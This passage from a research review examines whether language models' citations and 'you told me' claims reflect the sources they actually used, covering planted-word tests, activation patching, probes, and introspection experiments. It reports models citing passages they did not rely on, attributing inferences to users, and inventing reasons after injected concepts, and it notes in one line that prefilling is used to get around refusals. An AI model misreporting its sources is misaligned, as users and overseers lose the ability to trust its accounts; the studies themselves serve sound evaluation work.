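Their main measure uses passages that the software retrieved but the model did not cite for the claim. The researchers could work out in advance that the second term is zero for these passages. Removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, three datasets that draw on Wikipedia. It was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers.

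The second term needed new runs for random passages because the researchers had both replaced a whole passage and planted words. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After the researchers planted words in these passages, the new answer still cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Those rates alone don't show post-rationalization, because the researchers had selected passages that the first answer cited, so the rate without planted words was 100%. Subtracting the control gives a negative result, between −10 and −21 percentage points. A stricter count, which included only citations attached to the claim that had supplied the words, found a positive effect of 11 to 20 points, though three of the four datasets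 had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

The main measure has a related weakness. Its control rate is zero because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model had not cited for the claim, so the rate could only rise. If adding any text sometimes makes the model change its citations, those changes count as effects of the planted words. They did not add four unrelated words to test for this. The drop of 10 to 21 points in the other variant shows that citations do change after small edits, so some of the 14% may come from the edit itself rather than from matching words.

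### Why the two studies' figures differ

Both studies used Natural Questions, which allows a rough comparison.

| Passage that received the planted words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant but not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| Random | 12% | 10.8% |

One difference between the studies is which cases they counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, because a model often repeats its own phrasing without any planting. In their control runs, the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers. But this difference is too small to explain the gap. Even if the model had kept its old citation in every case that Wallat and colleagues left out, their 57% would fall only to between 36%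 and 40%.

The citation format may matter more. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation. Qwen had to choose one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping another. Adding a second passage that contains the same words is a smaller error than switching to it. The difference in format would also fit the similar results for random passages, which a model has little reason to add. But the two models also differ in size and training, and nobody has tested both with the same format.

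### Training on correct answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train some models to search for information. In RLVR, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations, using three search agents trained this way from the same Qwen model. The table shows the attributable rates for passages the model had not cited for the claim.

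| Questions from | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

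The likely reason is that the rewards did not depend on citations. An agent that named Heath Ledger would receive the same reward whether it cited the cartoon or the article about him. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but these did not depend on citations either.

The researchers turned off search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents were trained under different conditions, which may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. An agent that chooses its own passages might cite them differently.

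Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, penalizing a model whenever it cites a passage because of the planted words. This could make models less sensitive to matching words. But a model could also avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, and still cite documents it had not used.

### How one model decides to cite

The planting test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show how this happens inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the decision to cite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant one-sentence document and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to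 cite the document if it used it and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer, the model could write an opening bracket to start a citation or a period to end the sentence without one.

The two researchers then used activation patching, copying saved activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. Afendulev and colleagues used the same technique. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes copying in two directions. Denoising copies activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, which shows which activations are enough to restore a citation. Noising copies them the other way and shows which changes break it.

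To score a patch, the researchers subtracted the model's score for a period from its score for an opening bracket, then calculated how much of the difference between the two runs the patch had restored:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) ÷ (relevant run − irrelevant run)

For example, suppose the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations raises it from −2 to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

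The components they patched were of two kinds. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process the activations of each token separately. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. An MLP layer at the start of the model enriches the activations for "Uganda" in the document.
2. The model passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but copying only the activations at this word could restore or break the citation. They apparently mark the country as one that the document mentions.
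3. Many attention heads and MLP layers in the middle of the model add to the signal.
4. Later layers combine these signals at the end of the answer and make an opening bracket more likely than a period.

The paper calls this group of components an "attributional ensemble". Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This would be expected if the model cites only when several conditions hold together, because breaking any one of them would prevent the citation, and restoring one would not be enough while others still failed.

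The researchers then changed the strength of these components without copying anything between runs. Multiplying by 1.2 the outputs of the components that promoted citation restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying by 0.6 the outputs of the components that citation depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

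These interventions show that the components affect citation, but they may mainly change how readily the model cites. Across the full set of questions, strengthening the components increased correct citations but also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, and weakening them reduced both. This looks partly like what researchers studying human source memory call a change in response bias. Strengthening the components to 1.1 times their normal level gave the best balance between missed citations and citations of irrelevant documents.

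The same components also mattered in HotpotQA, a harder task where answering a question requires several documents. Strengthening them raised the number of questions with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still less than 2%.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation can run as a separate process alongside answering and rely on shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the document and the question. Their evidence that citation relies on matching names is stronger than their evidence that it is separate from answering, because a model that looks up Uganda's capital in the document must also match "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. The irrelevant documents lacked both the right country and the answer, so the experiment does not show what the model does with a document that mentions the country but not its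 capital, such as "Coffee is a major export of Uganda."

The main evidence that citing is a separate process from answering is that the activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their score compares only a bracket with a period, so a component that seems to promote citation may just delay the end of the sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score, or the method of disrupting a run, can lead to different conclusions about a model.

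### What a moved citation shows

In the first of the two Heath Ledger runs, the model cited the passage about Ledger and may well have used it. Only the citation in the second run is suspicious, and the researchers had altered the context for that run. Khan and Bhuyan's 14% figure for the Wikipedia datasets measures how often planted words lead the model to cite a passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They nevertheless conclude that roughly one citation in seven on those datasets is unfaithful.

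The second citation also has a more innocent explanation, which the paper acknowledges. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary now contained some of the answer's words, so citing it might be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation. In the Ledger example, the planted words stop before naming a role, so they support the answer poorly, but they follow a sentence about the Joker.

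Wallat and colleagues point out that their test works only if the added text does not change which passages the model uses for its answer. But a model given "Heath Ledger" in two passages may use both, even if it used only one before. Checking this would require evidence from the model's activations in both runs.

The test can also miss post-rationalization. Suppose a model answers every question from trained knowledge and then cites whichever passage shares the most words with its answer. After four words were added to the cartoon summary, the passage about Ledger would probably still share the most words, so the citation would not change. The model would pass the test even though none of its citations were faithful. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of unfaithful citations.

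### Changing the fact in the passage

A more direct test changes the information in the passages instead of adding words to one of them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number from the model's answer, usually a year, replaced it with a false one wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original has relied on trained knowledge. In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two of them. In another, it followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

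Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of answers from trained knowledge rose from 1.2% to 13.3%. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that van Dort and Heuss studied. Although these answers had no document to cite, 89% to 100% of them carried a citation in the four larger models, about the same as for answers from the passages.

These percentages also depend on how the researchers edit the text. An earlier version of the experiment changed the number in the passages but not in their titles, where the model could still read the original number. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate also varied with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false year was two to five years away from the true one to 16.3% when it was at least 120 years away. A model that doesn't repeat an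 absurd date may still have processed the passage and rejected the date as implausible. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but added that the source seemed wrong.

If the model repeats the true year after the edit, that does not prove it ignored the original passage either. When trained knowledge and a passage agree, as in the Berlin example, both may contribute, and either might be enough alone. The edit creates a conflict that did not exist in the first run, so it shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. This is useful to know, but it is not quite what faithfulness means. Removing a passage to test its influence has the same problem when the model could have answered without it.

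Abbas and colleagues also tested automatic checkers, models that judge whether a passage supports a statement. The checkers could not tell whether an answer came from trained knowledge or from the passages, with an AUC close to 0.5 for nearly every combination of checker and model. This result mostly reflects how badly the checkers handle wrong numbers, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from trained knowledge and a good checker should have noticed. Abbas and colleagues instead explain that a post-rationalized citation really does support its statement, so there is no error to find. That is true of ordinary citations like the one for Berlin, but not of citations to the edited passages for answers from trained knowledge.

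### "You told me" as a citation

"You told me you are vegetarian" resembles a citation to something the user wrote. Applying the two standards to this remark gives a table much like the one for Berlin, but neither standard exactly matches whether the remark is true.

| What the assistant could point to | Supports "is vegetarian"? | Helped produce the claim? | Is "you told me" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
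| The user's message "I'm vegetarian" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same message, but the model guessed from lentil recipes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The request for a vegetarian restaurant | No | Yes | No |
| The record "User is vegetarian", which a model inferred | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second row, the remark is true by luck. The user did state a diet, but the assistant would have said so even if they hadn't. This is post-rationalization, and it matters most when the user wants to change something, because deleting the cited message or record would not stop the assistant from making the same guess the next time the user asked for a lentil recipe.

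The third row resembles the document about Bonn, and it is the more typical error when an assistant mistakes its own inference for something the user said. The request led to the claim, so the citation would pass a test of influence alone. But the request doesn't support the claim, as someone could confirm by reading the user's message.

A citation to a stored inference can pass both tests, because the record supports the claim word for word and may be the reason the model made it. A model can therefore cite the record faithfully and still say "you told me" about something the user never said.

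Citations can also misrepresent what a user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. In one version, the user accepts, and in the other, the user moves on without answering. A memory system may store the same instruction in both cases. If the assistant later declined a pitch and explained "you told me to", it would cite its record accurately, but in the second case the user had never agreed.

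Access to the original conversation did not solve this. The team tested pairs of conversations where the assistant should act in the one where the user had accepted and ask first in the other. With the full history available, Qwen3.8-Flash handled both conversations correctly in 14% of pairs and a DeepSeek model in 7%. The tests measured an assistant's actions rather than its statements about its sources, and an assistant could also fail by asking when it already had permission. Even so, the results suggest that a model could cite the right conversation without having understood who agreed to what.

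The percentages from the citation experiments do not carry over directly to claims about users. Most of those experiments asked about public facts, which a model may have learned in training, unlike a private person's diet. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not follow the edited passages in 13.2% of cases when it could have given the answer without them, but in only 2.9% when it could not. So for most personal facts, a model will probably seldom rely on what it learned in training when a clear record contradicts it. But an assistant can still guess something about the user from a cue in the conversation or a stereotype, and then cite a record that happens to agree.

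A record's presence in the context doesn't prove that the model used it. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs of coding agents with three memory systems. An AI judge traced each stored entry through the agent's later actions and compared the entry with what the agent could already see. The agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant entries they received unused, depending on the memory system. Programming differs from personal conversation, and the judge could observe only the agents' recorded behavior. But in both settings, an action can match a memory even when the model would have taken it without that memory. If the user has just asked for a lentil recipe, a vegetarian suggestion is weak evidence that the assistant used its record of the user's diet.

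These citations are also harder for users to check than citations to public documents. A reader who doubts that Berlin is the capital of Germany can look it up elsewhere. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people remember, notes that nobody can look up what someone said in their own kitchen. The only other source is the person's own memory, which the assistant is meant to supplement. REMORA therefore stores a pointer to the source with every record.

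## Detecting from activations whether an answer came from the context

A model writes a citation as part of its text, and words that happen to match can change the citation. Activations may be better evidence because the model computes them while producing the answer. Two studies from 2026 examined activations for signs that a model was using its context or its trained knowledge.

### Making a model recall a name or read it

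To train a probe for this, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Earlier studies often gave a model a document that contradicted what it had learned, then labeled each answer by the side it matched. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such a probe may learn how a model handles contradictions, and not where its answers come from. Their own procedure, AttriWiki, tries to leave the model only one possible source:

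1. Software picks up to three names from a Wikipedia passage, such as people or places.
2. Three prompts test whether the model can produce each name unaided: a question, a short dialogue, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success counts as knowing it.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one, so the model has to read it.
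5. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model completes.

The fourth step removes a name, so both kinds of passage have gaps and a gap doesn't indicate the label. The team made between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The main probe is linear, but it reads all the layers at once. It first combines their activations h₁ to h_L into a weighted average:

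x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

It then scores x as an ordinary linear probe would. Training sets the layer weights α, which sum to 1, together with the probe's usual weights. The team trained the probe on 64% of the examples, chose settings on 16% and tested it on the remaining 20%. No Wikipedia article appears in more than one of these parts.

The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on macro-F1 using activations at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 using those at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 was close to plain accuracy here. Part of the probe's score may come from the text of the passages, because names a model has learned about tend to be more famous than names it hasn't. Classifiers given only the text, without activations from the tested models, scored 0.65 to 0.67.

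### Tests on other questions

Brink and colleagues then tried the probe, without retraining it, on questions from two public datasets.

| What the model received | What the probe answered |
|---|---|
| A question it couldn't answer alone, with a paragraph containing the answer | "Context" in 92–99.6% of cases |
| A question with no paragraph | "Trained knowledge" in 95.5–99.6% |
| A question it could answer alone, with a random paragraph | "Trained knowledge" in 92% |
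| A question with an unrelated paragraph that happened to contain the answer's words | The right source in 72% |
| A question it could answer alone, with a paragraph containing the answer | "Context" in 87% |

A probe that only detected whether a paragraph was present would pass the first two tests but fail the third. The fourth test resembles the planted words in the citation experiments, and matching words again lowered performance somewhat. A probe that used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier fell to 54%.

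Nobody knows which source the model used in the last test, because it could have used either. Brink and colleagues take the 87% as a sign that models prefer the context when both sources are available. But the probe may detect that the context contains a relevant answer, whether or not the model used it. The AttriWiki examples can't separate these possibilities, because the name was in the context only when the model couldn't recall it. The experiment by Afendulev and colleagues doesn't answer this question either.

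Contradictions are useful for testing a probe, despite the objection to training on them. If the context always contains a false answer, the probe can't identify which source the model followed just by detecting that answer. On these questions the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, while an earlier probe trained on contradictions scored 0.64 to 0.76. This is better evidence that the AttriWiki probe detects whether the model used the context, but its scores are well below 0.96 and varied greatly between kinds of fact.

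### The source of an answer and its accuracy

The team also checked whether answers were more often wrong when they came from an unsuitable source. When the model knew the answer and the paragraph was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more likely if the probe attributed the answer to the context. When the model needed the paragraph, errors were about 30% more likely if the probe attributed the answer to trained knowledge. These are correlations, and an unfamiliar question could produce both a wrong answer and unusual activations. The mismatches were also identified using the probe's own classifications.

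Many answers from the suitable source were also wrong. One reason, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that activations reflect whether a model relies on trained knowledge, and a false association can come from the same recall process as a true fact. A probe that detects an answer's source is therefore a poor test of whether the answer is true.

### Comparing runs with and without a document

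AttriWiki avoids cases where a model could get the same answer from its context or from what it learned in training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) starts with those cases, which can arise when the document in the context was also in the training data. The paper calls its method computational reality monitoring, after a term from psychology.

The model processes each prompt twice, once with the document and once without it. At each selected layer, the method subtracts one set of activations from the other and measures how far the difference points along a chosen direction:

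shift at layer ℓ = (activations with the document − activations without it) · v_ℓ

In the paper's symbols, this shift is LTS_ℓ = ⟨h_ℓᶜ − h_ℓ⁰, v_ℓ⟩, where v_ℓ is the direction in which the differences h_ℓᶜ − h_ℓ⁰ vary most across 100 sample passages. If the difference were (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), the shift would be 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the method still reduces each layer to one. A simple classifier combines the shifts from 10 to 23 layers with a few measures of how much the document changed the output, though those measures added almost nothing.

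The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Three standard methods rely on the probability a model assigns to a text, and the best of them for each model reached only 0.55 to 0.60. One of the three, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in the text, on the theory that a text the model has already processed should contain fewer very unlikely tokens.

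The classifier, however, predicts whether the document was probably in the training data. The researchers had no labels for the source of each answer, and Yu and colleagues emphasize that the method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A model can answer from the context even if the document was in its training data, and it can draw on similar training material if the document was not. The "memory" in the paper's subtitle is therefore something that training may have made available, and the experiment did not observe a model using it.

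### Old pages and new pages

Even as a detector of training data, the method has a serious problem, because a classifier could learn the age of a passage instead of whether the model had seen it. The main test used 125 older and 125 newer Wikipedia passages from a dataset called WikiMIA, and counted the older ones as seen in training and the newer ones as unseen. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) describes building WikiMIA from event pages created before 2017 and pages created after January 1, 2023. Yu and colleagues give February 2018 as the start of the newer group, but the groups differ in age on either account.

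Telling older passages from newer ones is easy without a language model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier that only counted words. On WikiMIA, it identified 94.7% of the older passages while mislabeling 5% of the newer ones. The best published method that examined a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. A rule that looked only for dates in the text identified 52.3%.

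The labels are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues tested models released in 2024. If the newer passages begin in 2018, as their paper states, the models had probably read many of them, since Wikipedia is a common source of training text. Some pages from 2023 could also be in the training data. A high score on such labels would be hard to explain except by features of the text, such as its age.

The paper gives some evidence against simpler explanations. When the team matched each older passage with a newer one on a similar topic, the AUC fell by at most 0.06 in the three models tested. But matching topics doesn't remove the age difference, since two football finals seven years apart still mention different players. The low scores of the standard methods don't rule out an effect of age either, because those methods measure only how predictable a passage is, while activations can carry its content,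 including clues to its date.

On a second dataset, of book excerpts, the AUCs were 0.84 to 0.97. Yu and colleagues say it compares books inside and outside a training collection. Shi and colleagues, who built it, report that the unseen books were first published in 2023, so it has a date gap too. Das and colleagues got an AUC of 0.91 on these excerpts by counting words.

On a third dataset, MIMIR, the AUC fell to about chance, between 0.485 and 0.552. One appendix of the paper attributes this to a mismatch between the groups, with seen documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and unseen ones from Wikipedia and patents. Another appendix describes both groups as Wikipedia articles, which is correct for this part of MIMIR. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took the two groups from the Pile's training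 and test sets, and *Gap-K%* (2026) also describes MIMIR as designed to minimize differences between them. In any case, a mismatch should make the groups easier to separate, so it can't explain a result at chance.

The missing date gap could explain the collapse, but so could the choice of models. MIMIR's labels are meant for models trained on the Pile, and Yu and colleagues tested other models, which may have been trained on the test articles as well. Both groups would then be training data, and even a perfect detector would score 0.5.

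A cleaner experiment would compare older and newer texts that the model had never seen. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) did this for Min-K% Prob with the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Min-K% Prob distinguished Wikipedia articles held out of training from articles written after 2023, even though the models had seen neither group. Yu and colleagues don't report a test like this. They also don't report results for a classifier that reads only the text, which *FiMMIA* (2025) recommends as the minimum any such method should beat.

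*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) notes that reported AUCs had stayed below 0.60 with properly matched groups. It found useful performance only with texts much longer than WikiMIA's 128-token passages, such as texts of 10,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues raised their scores to between 0.97 and 0.98 for three models by using the labels of 100 passages to choose the direction v, but they included those passages in the test. The age of the passages is the most likely explanation for most of their main result, and their study gives little evidence that activations can reveal the source of an answer.

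### Whether the model uses the signal

The AttriWiki results are stronger, but the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which a probe separated true from false statements best in the middle layers of small models. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer in a form a linear probe could detect. The same may happen to information about an answer's source. When Brink and colleagues limited their probe to the final layer, its score at the first token fell from about 0.92 to 0.84.

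To test whether a model uses this information when it answers, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answer changes. Yu and colleagues added random noise to blocks of layers. In one Qwen model, noise in layers 4 to 8 cut their classifier's AUC on the disturbed activations by about 0.4. This result helps locate the information the classifier needs, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that information to write its answer.

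*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) instead measured how scrambling part of a model's activations changed its answers. The scrambled part has little direct influence on the choice of the next word. In Qwen3-8B, scrambling it made the model much less likely to follow documents that contradicted its trained knowledge, but left its recall of facts largely intact. Scrambling a different part of the same layers damaged both. The model evidently needs something in the first part to follow its context, but that could be the document's content being carried to the answer, without any record of where that content came from.

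For a model to say "you told me" reliably, information about the source must also affect how the model describes that source. Neither probe study asked its models where their answers had come from.

### From documents to facts about a user

Even if a probe could perfectly detect whether an answer came from the context or from trained knowledge, it would still not distinguish what a user said from what a model guessed.

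| Origin of "you are vegetarian" | Where the information is | Perfect probe's answer | Is "you told me" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said in the current conversation | Context | Context | Yes |
| Record of a statement | Context | Context | Yes |
| Stored inference | Context | Context | No |
| Inference made now | A cue in the context and a generalization in the weights | Unclear | No |
| Invention | The weights | Trained knowledge | No |

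The probe would be most useful for detecting invented claims, such as those based only on generalizations about people. It could also help with famous users, since a model may have learned a lot about them in training. A private person's diet is rarely in the training data, so a correct claim about it nearly always depends on the context. For the same reason, computational reality monitoring would put almost every user's records in the unseen group, regardless of who wrote them.

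The inference made on the spot is hard to classify for a different reason. AttriWiki trains its probe on names that a model either recalls or reads, whereas guessing that a user is vegetarian from three lentil recipes takes both the recipes and a generalization about people who cook them. A probe trained on the two extremes might give this combination any score. A finer scale wouldn't help, because a model also needs trained knowledge to conclude that a user who writes "I eat no meat or fish" is vegetarian, and in that case it could fairly say "you told me".

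A suitable probe would need different labels. The definitions from Monteiro and colleagues are a reasonable start, because they treat an inference as a second step away from the user's words and trace each step to particular messages. The training data could be pairs of conversations in which the model makes the same claim in the same words, but the user writes "I'm vegetarian" in one and asks for a vegetarian restaurant in the other. Half of the users in each group would really be vegetarian, so that the probe can't use the claim's truth to predict its origin. Some conversations should include near misses such as "my sister is vegetarian", so that the probe can't rely on a single word. The test should also use attributes absent from training, such as jobs or pets, since a probe might otherwise learn only how people talk about food.

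Even then, a stated fact and a hint necessarily differ in the text, so software that only reads the conversation could often label the pair correctly, a problem AttriWiki largely avoids. Any probe would have to outperform that software. Activations may add little, as they did in a study of error detection. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first combined the information available from a model's output, and adding activations then raised the AUC by only about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

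Activations could contribute more when a conversation contains both a statement of the user's diet and a hint about it, such as lentil recipes. Reading the conversation doesn't show whether the model relied on the statement or guessed from the hint. Labels for these cases would have to come from experiments that show which message changed the answer. The dataset should also include pairs of records with identical contexts and different histories. No probe can do better than chance on these pairs, so a higher score would mean there is a mistake in the test.

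No published probe appears to separate facts that users stated from facts that a model inferred about them. Holmov and colleagues' probes for user attributes detect what a model represents about a user, but not where that information came from. The probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it separates statements that a source text supports from statements that it doesn't. Applied to a conversation, it might flag "you are vegetarian" as unsupported by a restaurant request. With Gemma-2-9B, its F1 score was 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions. The probe uses the activations of an observer model that reads the text, so it can show whether the text supports a claim, but not how the assistant arrived at it. It would also need the March conversation itself, because the record "User is vegetarian" fully supports the claim.

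## Whether models can report their own internal states

A user can ask a model, "Did I tell you that, or did you guess?" The model may answer correctly just by rereading the conversation. If it has said that the user is vegetarian, and the user's only message about food asked for a vegetarian restaurant, the correct answer is "I guessed", which anyone who read the conversation could give. The word-pair test has the same limitation, because the prompts showed which words were blank. To test whether a model can report how it arrived at a claim, researchers have to change something inside the model that the text does not reveal.

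### What makes a report introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

1. Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. Grounding: the description depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written, where the model could simply read it.
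4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

A model that calls itself a language model because it was trained to say so is accurate but fails the second condition. The fourth condition is harder to test. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that Claude models meet this condition.

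Researchers differ on what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal case, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature (a setting that controls how random its choice of words is), but reject a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing. Lindsey prefers a stricter definition, under which the model must have a more reliable route to the answer than an outsider with the same amount of computing. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models predicted their own behavior in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on that behavior did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though unevenly across models and tasks. But a model can predict what it would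 do by privately working out its answer, which reveals little about how it reached an answer it has already given.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily visible text can account for an answer that seems introspective. The paper reexamines an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models read false statements that contradicted their trained knowledge, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The original team used the models' activations to measure how strongly the true and false answers each figured in the processing, and sorted the results into three levels. After seeing some examples, the models had to predict these levels. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored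 50% and 55%. They suspect that it picked up how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably.

An assistant could take the same shortcut. Users often state their names but seldom describe their expertise, so a model that labeled names "you told me" and expertise "I inferred it" would often be right, even if it had no information about how it arrived at a particular claim.

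### Concept injection

Lindsey's main technique is concept injection, which means adding a direction for a concept to a model's activations while the model reads and answers a different prompt. The direction for "bread" is the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" minus the average activations for other words. In the basic test, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one.

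A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the concept word and also named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models reported no injected thoughts. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

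At these rates, only a "yes" from the model would be informative. If half of all trials contained an injection, a "no" would lower the probability that a given trial contained one from 50% to about 44%. In one failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to source monitoring. The model read a sentence while the software injected an unrelated word at the same tokens. The model often named the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All the Claude models performed well above chance on both tasks. The injected word therefore did not simply replace what the model had read. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising, because earlier research had shown that models represent text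 and more abstract ideas separately.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Software can write part of an assistant's reply and let the model continue as if it had written that part itself. This is called prefilling, and people sometimes use it to get around a model's refusals. Lindsey used it to test whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else has placed in its reply:

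1. The model reads a sentence and a request to say the first word that comes to mind.
2. The software fills in the reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude models usually said, correctly, that the word "bread" in their replies was an accident. But a reader could have concluded the same from the text, since "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. Lindsey therefore reran the test, injecting the direction for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. The text was the same, but the model now tended to say it had meant the word. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread.

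Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often each model called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant it. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching word slightly past the middle of the model's layers clearly lowered this rate. The effect depended on the match, as shown by a control that injected a random other word to account for the disturbance itself. Injecting the matching word later, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

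The model's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared, which is good evidence of grounding. But the planted trace also made the answer false, because the software had still chosen the word.

Lindsey suggests a modest mechanism, in which the model could compare the word that appeared with its earlier prediction of which words were likely to come next. The best layer for detecting injected thoughts was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The best layer for this test was a different one, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

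Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, models never encounter injected concepts in normal use, and the directions may carry meanings besides the intended word. The Claude models also differ in too many ways to tell why some did better. The two most capable ones did best, which suggests that newer models could improve on these results. Lindsey finished the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

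### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. But they named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

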